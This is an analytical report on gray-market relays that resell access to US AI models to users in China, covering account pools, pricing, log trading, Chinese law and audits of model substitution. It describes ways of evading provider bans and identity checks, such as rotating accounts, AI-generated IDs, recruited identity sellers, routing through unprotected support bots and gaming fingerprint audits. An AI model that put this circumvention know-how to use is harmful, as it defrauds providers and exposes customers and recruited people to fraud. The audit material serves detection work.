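Much of the software behind relays is free and has ordinary uses. Of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified, 11 ran on open-source systems for combining and redistributing access to models. Willison (2026), a software developer, calls the most common programs legitimate products that can balance requests across a pool of credentials. A company might use one to share its OpenAI account among fifty employees. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) puts downloads of one such program at 1.25 million, so finding it on a server is weak evidence of what the server is for.

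A relay needs a pool of accounts because providers limit how much each account can use in a given period. With a single account, it would stall as soon as a few coding agents ran at once. The software tracks each account's remaining quota and sends the next request to one that has enough left. Xie and colleagues describe this load balancing, and limits on each account's simultaneous requests, as normal router functions.

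The software handles bans much as it handles outages. If an account stops working, the software marks it as failed and tries the request on another, a process called failover. Fastly's gateway does this too, but it moves down the customer's chosen list of providers and starts again at the top for each new request. A relay can switch between accounts at the same provider, so a customer may notice only a short delay when the provider bans one. The operator then has to replace the banned account. According to Qian, operators also rotate accounts before the provider flags them.

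The intermediary's software bills customers separately from the provider. It gives each customer a key, records the tokens used with it and deducts the cost from a prepaid balance. Like a lawful router, it can also convert requests between providers' formats. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a House Foreign Affairs Committee report that puts open-source relay tools at the core of the access infrastructure. The committee found that two of the projects it examined had been copied and modified about 11,000 times, though many of those copies may never have served a customer.

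Some relay software also turns subscriptions into API access. Providers charge by the token for API use, but they also sell monthly subscriptions, with a fixed price and a usage allowance, to people who use the provider's own apps and coding agents. A heavy user gets far more from a subscription than the same money would buy through the API. The relay accepts API requests from its customers and passes them on as use of a subscription account. Qian describes operators dividing a $200 monthly plan among several people by giving each an hourly token quota. If ten people shared the plan equally, each share would cost $20 a month. The provider priced the plan for one person, who doesn't work nights and weekends, but ten people can use up the allowance around the clock.

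Most of the relays that Team Cymru found ran either software with this conversion layer or an older program that the software replaced. Markovic reports that the software's latest version also has a "prompt-audit" feature. An operator could use this to stop requests that might get an account banned, or to collect customers' code for sale. Team Cymru's findings don't show which use is more common. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about the second possibility in June 2026, citing the risks of privacy breaches and illicit data trading.

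### Four pathways to the same model

A relay with an account pool is one way for a barred customer to reach a US model. The other ways break different rules, and different companies could notice them.

The simplest way is through a lawful router that doesn't check its customers carefully. The router has its own account and the provider's permission, but a programmer in Shanghai signs up while appearing to be somewhere else. This breaks the router's terms and the provider's regional restriction. The router may also be in breach if it promised the provider to keep such customers out. The router is most likely to notice, because it has the sign-up details, the payment record and the IP address of each request. The provider sees only the router, unless the router passes on some of this information.

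US officials say that Chinese laboratories have used routers in this way, though the public evidence doesn't show whether the routers had permission. OpenAI told a House committee that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek used "obfuscated third-party routers" to get around its restrictions, according to Just Security. In September, the US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which describes aggregators that automatically obscure information about their users. A router that deliberately hides its customers from the provider is hard to excuse as careless, and it may really be a relay.

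Chinese companies can also reach US models through cloud platforms, which sell access to other companies' models alongside storage and computing power. A Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary can buy access to Claude through its cloud account. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, cites reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to get around Anthropic's restrictions.

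The subsidiary can give its real name and address, pay its own bills and still break Anthropic's ownership rule. The cloud company is best placed to notice because it holds the contract and knows who pays. But the subsidiary would pass a location check, so the cloud company would have to look into who owns it.

A relay with an account pool breaks more rules than either of these. It resells access without the provider's approval, serves users whom the provider bars, and uses accounts registered to people other than those sending the requests. It generally breaks Chinese rules too. Qian writes that offering AI services in China without registration and a security assessment is illegal, although small relays usually escape punishment, and that the risk grows with the business. The relay's operator can see everything but has no reason to report it. The provider has to infer from the behavior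 of the accounts that a relay is using them. The hosting company can see the Chinese addresses connecting to the server, if it looks, and the payment company can see many small payments to one seller.

The last pathway is a chain of resellers. Qian describes sellers who buy access wholesale from a relay and repackage it for individual customers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. So a programmer may buy from a shop that buys from one relay, which buys from another. Each intermediary decrypts the request, replaces the key with its own and sends it on. They all break the ban on unauthorised resale, and any of them could copy the programmer's code.

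Hardly anyone in a long chain of intermediaries can see both ends. Crosley points out in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that the customer's software sets only the first hop. The provider sees only the last hop, and a relay in the middle knows the reseller that pays it and the supplier it pays, but may know nothing about the programmer or the account that finally reaches the model. Wu and colleagues note that a customer who receives an altered answer may be able to tell that something is wrong, but not which intermediary altered it.

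The last intermediary may be a business that doesn't know it is involved. Willison reports that some sellers route requests through other companies' unprotected customer-support bots. Liu and colleagues tested a related risk by putting poorly secured decoy routers online, and outsiders used two billion billed tokens through them. A provider that traced such traffic would find a real company with a genuine account, and the company might not notice the problem until it saw its bill.

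### Why Anthropic speaks of a "hydra cluster"

Large operations can combine these pathways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) uses the term "hydra cluster" for a network of fraudulent accounts that spreads traffic across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms. Anthropic writes that these networks have no single point of failure and that a new account replaces each one it bans.

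Anthropic reported a network of 20,000 accounts. If the network spread its traffic evenly, banning one account would remove 0.005% of its capacity, and banning a thousand in a day would remove 5%. The remaining 19,000 could make up for the loss by each carrying about 5% more traffic. Customers would hardly notice unless the accounts were already close to their limits.

A ban also leaves most of the business in place. The relay loses one of the credentials it uses to reach the provider but keeps its server, software, customers and their prepaid balances. Qian argues that even if the provider closes down a whole operator, the account suppliers and customers remain, and a new relay can be running within hours. That speed is uncertain because Qian's evidence comes partly from informal conversations, but the claim fits the division of labour in the market. Few participants run more than one or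 two links of the supply chain, so closing one business seldom disables the rest.

The operator still has to replace a banned account and loses any credit or subscription time left on it. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* warns that sudden cut-offs can disrupt buyers' complex workflows. The pool of accounts shrinks only if the provider bans them faster than the operator can replace them, which depends on what new accounts cost and how quickly the provider detects them.

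Anthropic's account of who runs these networks is closer to Qian's than Qian's criticism suggests, because Anthropic also says that laboratories buy from commercial services that resell access. The two accounts differ mainly over the mixture of traffic. Anthropic says that the 20,000-account network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. A relay that sells to anyone would produce the same mixture without trying, so the mixture alone doesn't show what the operator intended. In either case, it makes the provider's job harder, because a suspicious account may also carry unrelated requests, such as a student's homework questions.

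The relays are also spread across many hosts. Markovic reports that Team Cymru found its first 10,867 relays on 457 networks, with no hosting company accounting for more than about 11% of them. Even the largest host could therefore remove only that share by evicting all the relays it hosts.

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies' systems switch automatically to another pathway when a provider blocks one. If Anthropic closes a thousand accounts on its own API, the same requests can still reach its models through a cloud company, under different account names and on a different company's bill. The three agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare their records, since each company's records cover only part of the traffic.

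## Who sells relayed access, and why is it so cheap?

Most sellers are small traders, though a few large ventures have famous founders. Relays commonly charge 1 yuan, about 14 cents, for usage that costs a dollar from the provider. They can charge so little mainly because they pay even less for the accounts in their pools. Some also deliver less than the customer ordered, and some may sell their customers' logs.

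### The supply chain

Qian traces the trade from the creation of an account to the programmer who uses it. Account merchants open accounts in bulk with Anthropic or another provider, or acquire existing ones, and sell them to relays. The merchants depend on platforms that rent out foreign phone numbers for sign-up codes, suppliers of foreign payment cards, and engineers who study the provider's software to learn how it detects abuse.

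The relay operator buys the accounts, runs the server and collects the money. Customers buy from the operator directly or through resellers. Tech星球's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes sales agents who earn a commission of 20% to 40% on sales.

Few firms run the whole chain, because its jobs require different skills. Someone who can find people to pass an identity check in Kenya isn't necessarily good at keeping a server running or answering complaints on WeChat. Specialisation also makes a relay cheap to start. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report on the trade in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, quotes an operator who estimates that a new relay needs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, or roughly $280 to $700. It also mentions a factory worker who built one from a tutorial and took in between 1,000 and 10,000 yuan a day in customer top-ups.

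This division of labour also helps relays recover from bans. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column retelling The Information's reporting, describes separate businesses that replace banned accounts within 24 hours. But replacements cost money, so bans can still raise prices even when they don't interrupt the service.

### The people behind the accounts

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, sellers respond with AI-generated documents and faces. Where those fail, Qian says, agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the check in person for accounts that someone else will use.

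Qian bases this on informal conversations and desk research, and gives no figure for how many people have sold their identities this way. An earlier example involved Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises to prove they are human. Merchants collected iris scans in Cambodia and Kenya, and the scans sold for less than $30.

The people recruited take on a risk that may long outlast the account. A buyer who has someone's face and documents can also use them to open a bank account for fraud or invent an employment record, and the police will look first for the person in the photograph. Other people may not know they are involved. 안 writes that some sellers open accounts with email addresses and identity details left over from earlier cryptocurrency and online shopping businesses.

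### What one yuan buys

At 1 yuan per dollar of official usage, the customer pays about 14% of the official price. Ten million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $500 from OpenAI but would cost 500 yuan, or about $70, at this rate.

Sellers usually quote a multiplier (倍率), the fraction of the official price that the customer pays. With a multiplier of 0.1, the customer pays 10% of the official price. The offers below, all from 2026, show how low prices can go.

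| Offer | Price for $1 of official usage | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Usual relay price, according to Qian | 1 yuan, about 14 cents | 86% |
| A seller that Okta examined | 5 to 15 cents | 85% to 95% |
| An advertisement quoted by 中国新闻周刊 | 7 cents | 93% |
| The lowest multiplier the magazine mentions | 3 cents | 97% |
| A relay that Tech星球 observed | 0.18 yuan, about 2.5 cents | 97% |

Ordinary wholesale discounts are too small to explain these prices. Tech星球 puts the usual corporate discount at about 30%, so a reseller would still pay 70 cents for a dollar's worth of access at official prices, which it then sells for 14 cents. An operator whom 中国新闻周刊 calls Mo Li says a relay with costs below a tenth of the official price is generally using illicit supply.

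Chinese developers call the relay business "one fish, three meals" (一鱼三吃) because an operator can profit from the same customer in three ways. It can resell access it got cheaply, deliver less than it charges for, and sell the record of what the customer did.

### Cheap accounts

Sharing a subscription can produce an 86% discount by itself. Suppose a relay's customers draw $2,000 worth of usage, at API prices, from one of Anthropic's $200 monthly plans. With the discount they pay $280, which leaves the relay $80 after the cost of the plan. The relay breaks even at about $1,430 of usage. If Anthropic bans the account after two weeks, when customers have used only $1,000 worth, the relay has taken in $140 and lost $60 on the plan. The discount a relay can offer therefore depends on how long its accounts last before Anthropic bans them.

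In an example from Tech星球, a relay buys 100 monthly plans at $200 each and splits each plan among 20 people, who each pay $50 a month. The relay takes in $100,000 a month and pays $20,000 for the plans, which leaves $80,000, or 560,000 yuan. The article calls this net profit, but it doesn't subtract the cost of servers, agents' commissions or banned accounts. Each group of 20 pays $1,000 for a $200 plan, so customers save money only if they would otherwise spend more than $50 a month on the API.

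Free credit is another source of cheap access. Qian reports that account merchants collect the $5 that Anthropic gives to new accounts. That credit sells for about 70 cents at the usual relay price, so the merchant profits only if creating the account costs less than that. One seller that Okta examined said on its website that it pooled cloud accounts with larger free credits, such as $100 from Amazon. Each $100 credit would bring in $5 to $15 at 5% to 15% of the official price. A second seller said its discounts came from credits meant for start-ups.

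These statements make free credit one of the better-documented sources of cheap supply, but both sellers were small, with fewer than 1,000 users each. Okta believes that Chinese-language services are more numerous and much larger. No one has published a breakdown of what the Chinese relays' pools contain. Qian also lists unused quotas and discounts for companies and universities as sources, and Tech星球 mentions employees who connect their employer's cheap or unlimited access to a private relay.

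Accounts bought with stolen payment cards cost the relay almost nothing, but Qian found it difficult to verify what share they make up. 字母榜's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on OpenAI's approval rule, says the accounts in these pools come mainly from theft, leaks and discounted subscriptions, but gives no figures for each source. It also says the pools sell access at 5% to 30% of the official price.

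The lowest prices are hard to explain without theft, free credit or a cheaper model. The relay in the last row of the table sold 100 million tokens for 36 yuan, and suppliers at its level charged 10 yuan for them. The tokens were officially worth $200 by the relay's own exchange rate, so suppliers were charging less than 1% of the official price. To match that price, a $200 plan would have to yield more than $28,000 of usage in a month.

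### Selling less than the customer ordered

A relay can also save money by answering with a cheaper model and labelling the result as the expensive one. Suppose it sells a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra for $7, which is 14% of OpenAI's price. If it sends the requests to a model that costs $2 per million output tokens, it makes $5 without using stolen accounts. A German research group, Qian's main source on this point, tested relays and caught them swapping models.

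The evidence that relays inflate token counts is weaker. 钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦*, a Chinese account of the trade told partly through a former operator, describes relays that record 10,000 tokens as 20,000 or 30,000. Customers can't check the count against the provider's bill, which goes to the account holder. If a relay advertises an 86% discount, it charges 14 cents on the dollar. Doubling the count raises the actual price to 28 cents, and tripling it raises the price to 42 cents, a discount of only 58%. Frequent changes of account can also raise a customer's bill without any cheating, and Qian notes that an outsider can't easily distinguish this from inflated counts.

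Relay operators also make money without supplying tokens. Customers pay in advance, and Tech星球 reports that 90% of people who buy a 199-yuan package never use it up. Some operators disappear with their customers' balances. Others earn more from charging newcomers for lessons on opening a relay than from selling access. A trainer told the outlet that people who made a million yuan a month got much of it from students, and that most of them did so before the market became crowded.

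### The trade in logs

Logs from coding agents are especially valuable because they contain real engineering problems, the model's attempts to solve them, and signs of which solution the programmer accepted. Several Chinese developers have said that reselling access merely attracts customers and that resellers make their real profit from the logs. Qian could not verify this in May 2026.

Accounts differ on whether relays sell their customers' conversations. A partner in a service that tests relays told Tech星球 that would-be buyers often approach relays, mostly on behalf of third parties who want data for distillation. The partner also said that most relays keep no logs because they know selling them is illegal. This is the relays' own account, and they would have good reason to deny selling logs. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told 中国新闻周刊 that some people do package customers'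 conversations and sell them to model developers. None of these accounts includes a specific sale or a price.

According to 안, Anthropic made a more specific allegation in September, that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought records of relay users' conversations with Claude from a data vendor and used them for distillation. This is evidence of at least one sale, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and the allegation does not show how many relays sell logs. Whether relays regularly earn money from such sales remains unverified.

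Low prices don't prove that relays sell logs. Qian argues that a relay has to sell logs to charge 5% or 10% of the official price. But the seller in Okta's report attributed the same prices to free credit, and a relay with stolen accounts could charge even less.

### From a Beijing office building to b.ai

The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, where one occupant said that six of the roughly 30 tenants sold Chinese customers access to Claude and other US models. According to 안, The Information estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of such sellers nationwide.

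*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes sellers advertising openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. Chainalysis found that 40% of the services accept cryptocurrency, which the headline of 方 (2026), *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款*, misreports as the share of transactions paid that way. A service that accepts cryptocurrency may still receive nearly all its money through WeChat. Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after a new US model comes out, although it can't confirm the cause.

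Cryptocurrency also helps relays pay the providers. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Economist into payment cards that draw on a cryptocurrency balance. Some issuers asked for no identification, and some advertised this. Such a card can look like any other Visa or Mastercard to the provider, so a relay in China can use it to pay for accounts that appear to belong to someone elsewhere.

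Two much larger ventures opened on 1 May 2026. Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, launched b.ai, which offers Claude, GPT, Gemini and Chinese models through one key. Sun promised subsidies of at least 100,000 yuan and ten billion tokens a day, and claimed 1.7 million registered users within a week. By early July, according to 字母榜, b.ai had more than two million users and had handled up to 18.69 billion tokens in a day. That peak works out to about 9,300 tokens per registered user, less than half of what a coding agent may send in a single request, so many of those users were probably inactive.

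Customers can sign in to b.ai with a blockchain wallet, pay anonymously, and get a discount for paying in the stablecoin USDT. 字母榜 reports that b.ai also invests customers' unspent stablecoins. That gives it a reason to want large balances, just as a small relay benefits when customers never use up their packages.

Fu Sheng, who heads the software company Cheetah Mobile, launched the second venture, EasyRouter, which offers more than 40 models at 15% off. A company that gets volume discounts could afford this without illicit accounts. Fu says EasyRouter connects to the models through official channels and is a certified partner of Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business.

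The Chinese press calls both ventures transfer stations, but neither that label nor their size shows whether they have the providers' permission. Since 20 November, both have needed OpenAI's approval to offer its models. 字母榜 considered EasyRouter the kind of company that could apply, but expected approval to be much harder to get for b.ai, which would have to investigate abuse by customers whose names it doesn't know.

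A Chinese AI developer may also have sold relayed access. According to a column by An, Anthropic's September report accused MiniMax of running a proxy service through a separate company that concealed the connection. The service allegedly sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. An discloses that he works with MiniMax on its entry into the Korean market.

### What Chinese law says

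Shao told 中国新闻周刊 that a company can lawfully resell Chinese models if it holds an internet content (ICP) licence and signs agency agreements with the developers. But Claude and GPT have no lawful agents in mainland China, so in Shao's view no licence or corporate structure can make a relay for them fully compliant.

Whether an operator has committed a crime depends partly on how the relay gets its access. Shao explains that courts could treat a provider's login checks, device recognition and address limits as technical protection. Someone who reverse-engineers a way around them might be guilty of intruding into a computer system, or of supplying tools for doing so. Shao estimates that an operator turning over 500,000 yuan a month, with more than 10,000 users, could face three to seven years in prison. Chinese criminal law may therefore protect the barriers American companies use to keep out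 Chinese users.

Mo Li, who shares single accounts among dozens of customers, argues that relays are not illegal in themselves, but that fake registrations, stolen cards and forged requests are. Tech星球, however, compares relays for foreign models to private VPNs, which open an unauthorised channel across the border. If that comparison holds, an operator who paid full price for every account could still be breaking the law.

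A relay that sends customers' code, contracts and conversations to a server abroad is also subject to rules on exporting data. Above a certain scale, it must pass a security assessment, sign a standard contract or obtain certification. Shao says the data laws don't exempt small businesses, and that an operator who ignores these duties could also face charges over customers' personal information.

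### What Beijing did in 2026

In May 2026, Qian wrote that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to stop developers from using US models. The government took stricter action over the rest of the year, though well short of a general ban.

In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a campaign against misuse of AI, with unregistered AI services among its targets. By July it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products and removed over 1,300 AI listings from sale, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The regulator's summary does not mention relays, so these figures don't show how many it closed.

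One criminal case did involve a relay. In May, an operator in Shanghai announced that police had held them for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, then released them on bail. According to 中国新闻周刊, the operator expected a conviction, had handed over the proceeds and could not refund customers. Other operators closed their relays after reading the announcement, and some suppliers began requiring an ICP licence from anyone who wanted to resell their access.

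The Ministry of State Security's warning followed on 8 June. Besides the trade in customers' data, it described relays that pass off weak models as strong ones and relays that plant malicious code on customers' computers to steal passwords and keys. The ministry's stated concern was the intermediaries' conduct, and it did not forbid people to use US models, though TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* presents the warning as part of a wider Chinese retreat from Western technology.

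In September, two parts of the Chinese government responded differently to American accusations of distillation. The Commerce Ministry defended distillation as a common technique and threatened to respond if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Two weeks later, An writes, The Information reported that the internet regulator had questioned all seven companies named by Anthropic and was now focusing on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic had accused both of secretly forwarding their customers' questions, some containing Chinese police data, to Claude. An infers that the regulator objected more to the data leaving China than to the use of an American model. The regulator had not decided on any penalties.

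A Shanghai court later sentenced a defendant in what 检察日报's *用AI攻破AI，“薅”算力被判刑* (2026) calls the city's first case of using AI to forge signatures and steal a model's computing power. The case concerned stolen access, so it doesn't settle whether an operator can share accounts it has paid for.

It is hard to tell how much the crackdown shrank the market. 钛媒体 cites a rough estimate by people in the trade that 60% to 70% of the relays they could find online had vanished within three months of May. Many relays last only one to three months anyway, and a security team that revisited a group of relays after six months found that more than 70% of their addresses no longer worked. The police may have driven operators out faster than usual, but some relays return under a new web address, so a dead address could equally belong to a relay that has moved.

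## How much traffic passes through relays, and do buyers get the real model?

Nobody has measured the total traffic. The best evidence comes from Team Cymru, which has found more than 80,000 relays by scanning but has published traffic figures for only a few hundred of them. Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. In each of two audits, a little under half of the services or models tested gave answers that didn't match the official ones, though a mismatch doesn't always mean a different model.

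### What Team Cymru counted

Markovic reports that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in an eight-day scan of the internet and that its count later passed 80,000. The increase could reflect a longer search as much as a growing market.

Team Cymru's scan counts servers running relay software. Of the first 10,867 servers counted, 9,456 ran one program, 1,353 ran the same developer's earlier program, and only 58 ran anything else. But 11 of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified ran mainly on a different family of programs. The scan probably detects one family well but misses many relays that use another.

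The count could also be too high. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, notes that companies typically use such gateways to store repeated answers and cut their token costs. A programmer who shares an account with three friends may run the same software as a business with 10,000 customers, and that business may run it on a dozen servers. The figure of 80,000 therefore doesn't measure the number of businesses or the amount of traffic.

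Evidence of Chinese use comes from a much smaller cluster of 304 relays on servers rented from a few US hosting companies. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to these relays. Over eight days in late August 2026, they uploaded about 14 terabytes (TB) and downloaded more than 7 TB.

That is up to 3.5 gigabytes (GB) uploaded per address, or about 440 megabytes a day. On the decoy relays that Liu and colleagues ran, two billion tokens took up about 13 GB, according to Crosley, or 6.5 bytes per token. At that rate, each address in Team Cymru's cluster sent the equivalent of nearly 70 million tokens a day, or more than 3,000 requests of 20,000 tokens each. Few programmers work at that pace, so many of the addresses probably belong to offices, resellers or networks that put many customers behind one address. Some of the traffic may also be images rather than text.

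### Does a 58-to-1 ratio point to distillation?

Team Cymru also identified 17 relays that connected directly to Anthropic. They sent Anthropic roughly 81 GB of data and received about 1.4 GB, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic writes that so much uploaded data could fit automated, large-scale querying, but Team Cymru couldn't confirm distillation because it didn't have the text of the requests.

The simplest kind of distillation would produce the opposite ratio. A lab that wants long answers to train on can send a 200-token question and get a 2,000-token answer, or ten tokens received for each one sent.

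Coding agents send far more tokens than they receive, because each request repeats the earlier steps of the task. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds a 500-token answer and 1,500 tokens of test results and newly opened files. The first request contains 20,000 tokens and the tenth 38,000. Over ten requests the agent sends 290,000 tokens and receives 5,000, which is also 58 to 1. The exact match is a coincidence of the round numbers, but sessions of other lengths give ratios of the same general size, from 40 to 1 for a single request to 98 to 1 for thirty.

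Bytes are only a rough guide to tokens. When a model's answer arrives a few words at a time, each piece carries technical labels that can take up more space than the words, though compression can shrink the total. Servers also send small packets to acknowledge the data they receive. At one 52-byte acknowledgement for every two full-size packets, a server receiving 81 GB would send back about 1.4 GB in acknowledgements alone. Servers often acknowledge less frequently than that, but if Team Cymru counted whole packets, the answers may have been only part of what the relays downloaded.

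The ratio doesn't rule out distillation. A laboratory might want coding sessions as training data, and collecting them would look the same as ordinary programming. It might also ask Claude to grade long texts and reply with only a score. The relay itself can also distort the ratio. Wu and colleagues tested one service that appeared to wrap requests in a coding program's instructions and reported about 59,500 extra input tokens per request. If a relay really adds that much text, short questions with 1,000-token answers will produce a ratio of about 60 input tokens to 1 output token.

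Coding is still the more likely explanation for most of this traffic. Liu and colleagues, who could read what passed through their decoys, found 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 398 projects or computers. Those sessions used OpenAI's models rather than Anthropic's, so they support the explanation only by analogy.

The 81 GB that went directly to Anthropic equals about 0.6% of the 14 TB that customers uploaded to the cluster. The rest may have gone to other providers, to Claude through a cloud platform, to another relay or to a cheaper model. The volume that customers send to a relay is therefore a poor measure of how much reaches Anthropic.

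### Payments and location as indirect evidence

Chainalysis found that payments to relays rose after launches of US models, which suggests that relay customers want the newest ones. The rise could also have come from relays advertising more heavily or offering a bonus on deposits when a new model came out.

Launches also come close together, which makes a normal week harder to define. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for example, came out a month apart. The wallets cover only part of the market, since most of the services in Chainalysis's survey didn't take cryptocurrency. Most importantly, a payment shows that someone wanted access but doesn't show whether the relay delivered the new model.

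Singapore's high use of Claude per person is even weaker evidence. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of Qian's report, names Singapore among the places whose servers developers in China connect to. A relay there would make a request from Shanghai look as if it came from Singapore. But Singapore is a rich city with many software companies and regional headquarters, which would raise its use of Claude even without relays.

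### How an auditor fingerprints a model

Since the relay controls the model name, an auditor has to identify the model from its answers. Models differ in their factual knowledge, phrasing, refusals and responses to odd instructions, and these traits together form a fingerprint.

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a tool that compares models by their answers to a fixed set of questions. It converts each model's answers into a list of numbers, so that models with similar answers are a short distance apart. The auditor puts the same questions to the relay and looks for the nearest known model. In this audit, OpenAI's own GPT-5 was at a distance of 13.1 from the stored record of GPT-5. The "GPT-5" that one relay sold was closest to GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open model, at a distance of 20.9.

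To check the method, the researchers built six test services, three honest and three that secretly used another model. LLMmap was correct 96% of the time. It wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. These rates apply to substitutions the researchers chose. A real relay may use a model that isn't in LLMmap's database, in which case the tool will still return the nearest match.

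Another method is to send the same prompt many times and compare the spread of answers. If the official model usually returns 42 when asked for a random number, but the relay's model usually returns 7, the two are probably different models or have different settings. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test of this kind as a second check, but it was less sensitive than their first and missed about 19% of the substitutions on their test services.

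Buyers can run simpler checks. Zhang and colleagues note that websites now offer to test whether a relay serves the model it advertises, and that some sellers display "model verification passed" badges. But a relay can pass a test and change models the next day, or recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Wu and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

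### The shadow API audit of late 2025

Qian's claim that relays swap models comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, a German research group. They identified 17 services but audited only three, choosing popular ones that sold a wide range of models, though people often cite the study as a test of all 17. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of the three, or 24 combinations of relay and model. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed the fingerprint test.

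The failures were of very different kinds.

| What the answers most resembled | Number of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A much smaller model from another developer | 4 | Sold as GPT-5, matched GLM-4-9B |
| The same developer's model without extended reasoning | 2 | Sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner, matched DeepSeek-Chat |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | Sold as GPT-5-mini, matched GPT-5 |
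| Another version of the same model | 1 | Sold as DeepSeek-Chat, matched a dated DeepSeek-V3 |

Only six of the eleven failures look like cases where the customer got something weaker. The study also included two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Seven of the 18 combinations involving OpenAI's or Google's models failed, and three of those seven matched a small open model. The study did not test any Claude model, although many relay customers want Claude most.

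Even in the clearest failures, where two relays' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, the fingerprint is reasonable evidence that something differed from GPT-5 but weak evidence that GLM-4-9B was behind it. The two relays scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test. GLM-4-9B should do far worse, since Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 3.33% on the same test. The relays may have used a stronger model that wasn't in the database, or sent only some requests to a cheap one.

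In the study's most quoted result, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through the relays. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test at all three relays, although *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* presents the result as an example of relays sending requests to an inferior model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays used the real model but switched off or sharply limited its reasoning to save money. The scores could also have dropped because responses were cut off before the model chose an answer. The three relays scored within one percentage point of each other, so they may have shared a supplier or the same faulty setting.

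A customer can therefore get the right model and still get bad answers. The cause would hardly matter to a hospital that built a tool on such a relay, but it matters a great deal for estimating how much access Chinese users have to US models, because someone using a badly configured Gemini is still using a US model.

### Twenty relays and two current models

Wu and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 services. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version answered reliably and that at least two cheaper models tended to get wrong. Some concerned recent events, and others tested abilities that smaller models lack. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's score with the official version's.

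Nine of the 20 services gave significantly different answers for at least one model. Seven of these were among the ten that charged less than the official price, and two among the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. A link between low prices and poor answers is therefore plausible but not established. In Zhang and colleagues' smaller sample, price didn't predict how far accuracy fell.

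Some gaps were too large to be due to chance. At one cheap relay, the model sold as Opus answered 41% of the questions correctly, against 100% for Opus through Anthropic's API, and the gap was almost the same when the researchers tested the relay again about two weeks later. If the real Opus was answering normally, it could have supplied no more than about 41% of the relay's answers. The researchers don't claim that the relay used a substitute, because added instructions or changed settings can also lower accuracy.

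Results for other relays changed between rounds. Of the 35 combinations that the researchers tested twice, seven passed once and failed once. One service that charged the official price matched Astra in the first round, then fell 25 points behind. In some trials its "Astra" responded that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet, but in others it answered the same questions correctly. This pattern is consistent with the relay having begun to send some requests to an older model.

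The audit could miss a relay that substituted another model for only some requests. In simulations, the researchers replaced some of Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. Their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time when they replaced a quarter of the answers, and 78% of the time when they replaced half.

The same study provides better evidence on token counts than former operators' stories do. For one question that OpenAI counted as 36 input tokens, three relays reported about 4,400. The researchers could check their balance at one of these relays, and it had charged them for the extra tokens, although most were cached (recently processed) tokens, which are cheaper. The relay may have added long instructions to the question or inflated the count.

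These 20 services are not typical of the Chinese market. The researchers sent their requests from the United States and included only services with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal. They counted any price more than 5% below the official one as low. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) tracks 49 relays that serve mainland China and finds median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. Relays that sell at those prices have a stronger motive to substitute models, but they may also have free credit or stolen accounts, so Wu and colleagues' failure rate can't simply be applied to them.

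### Tampering and stolen credentials

A genuine model's answer can still change on its way back to the customer. Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers, bought from Taobao and other online shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley says most came from Chinese-language sources, so the sample is closer to the relays Chinese programmers use.

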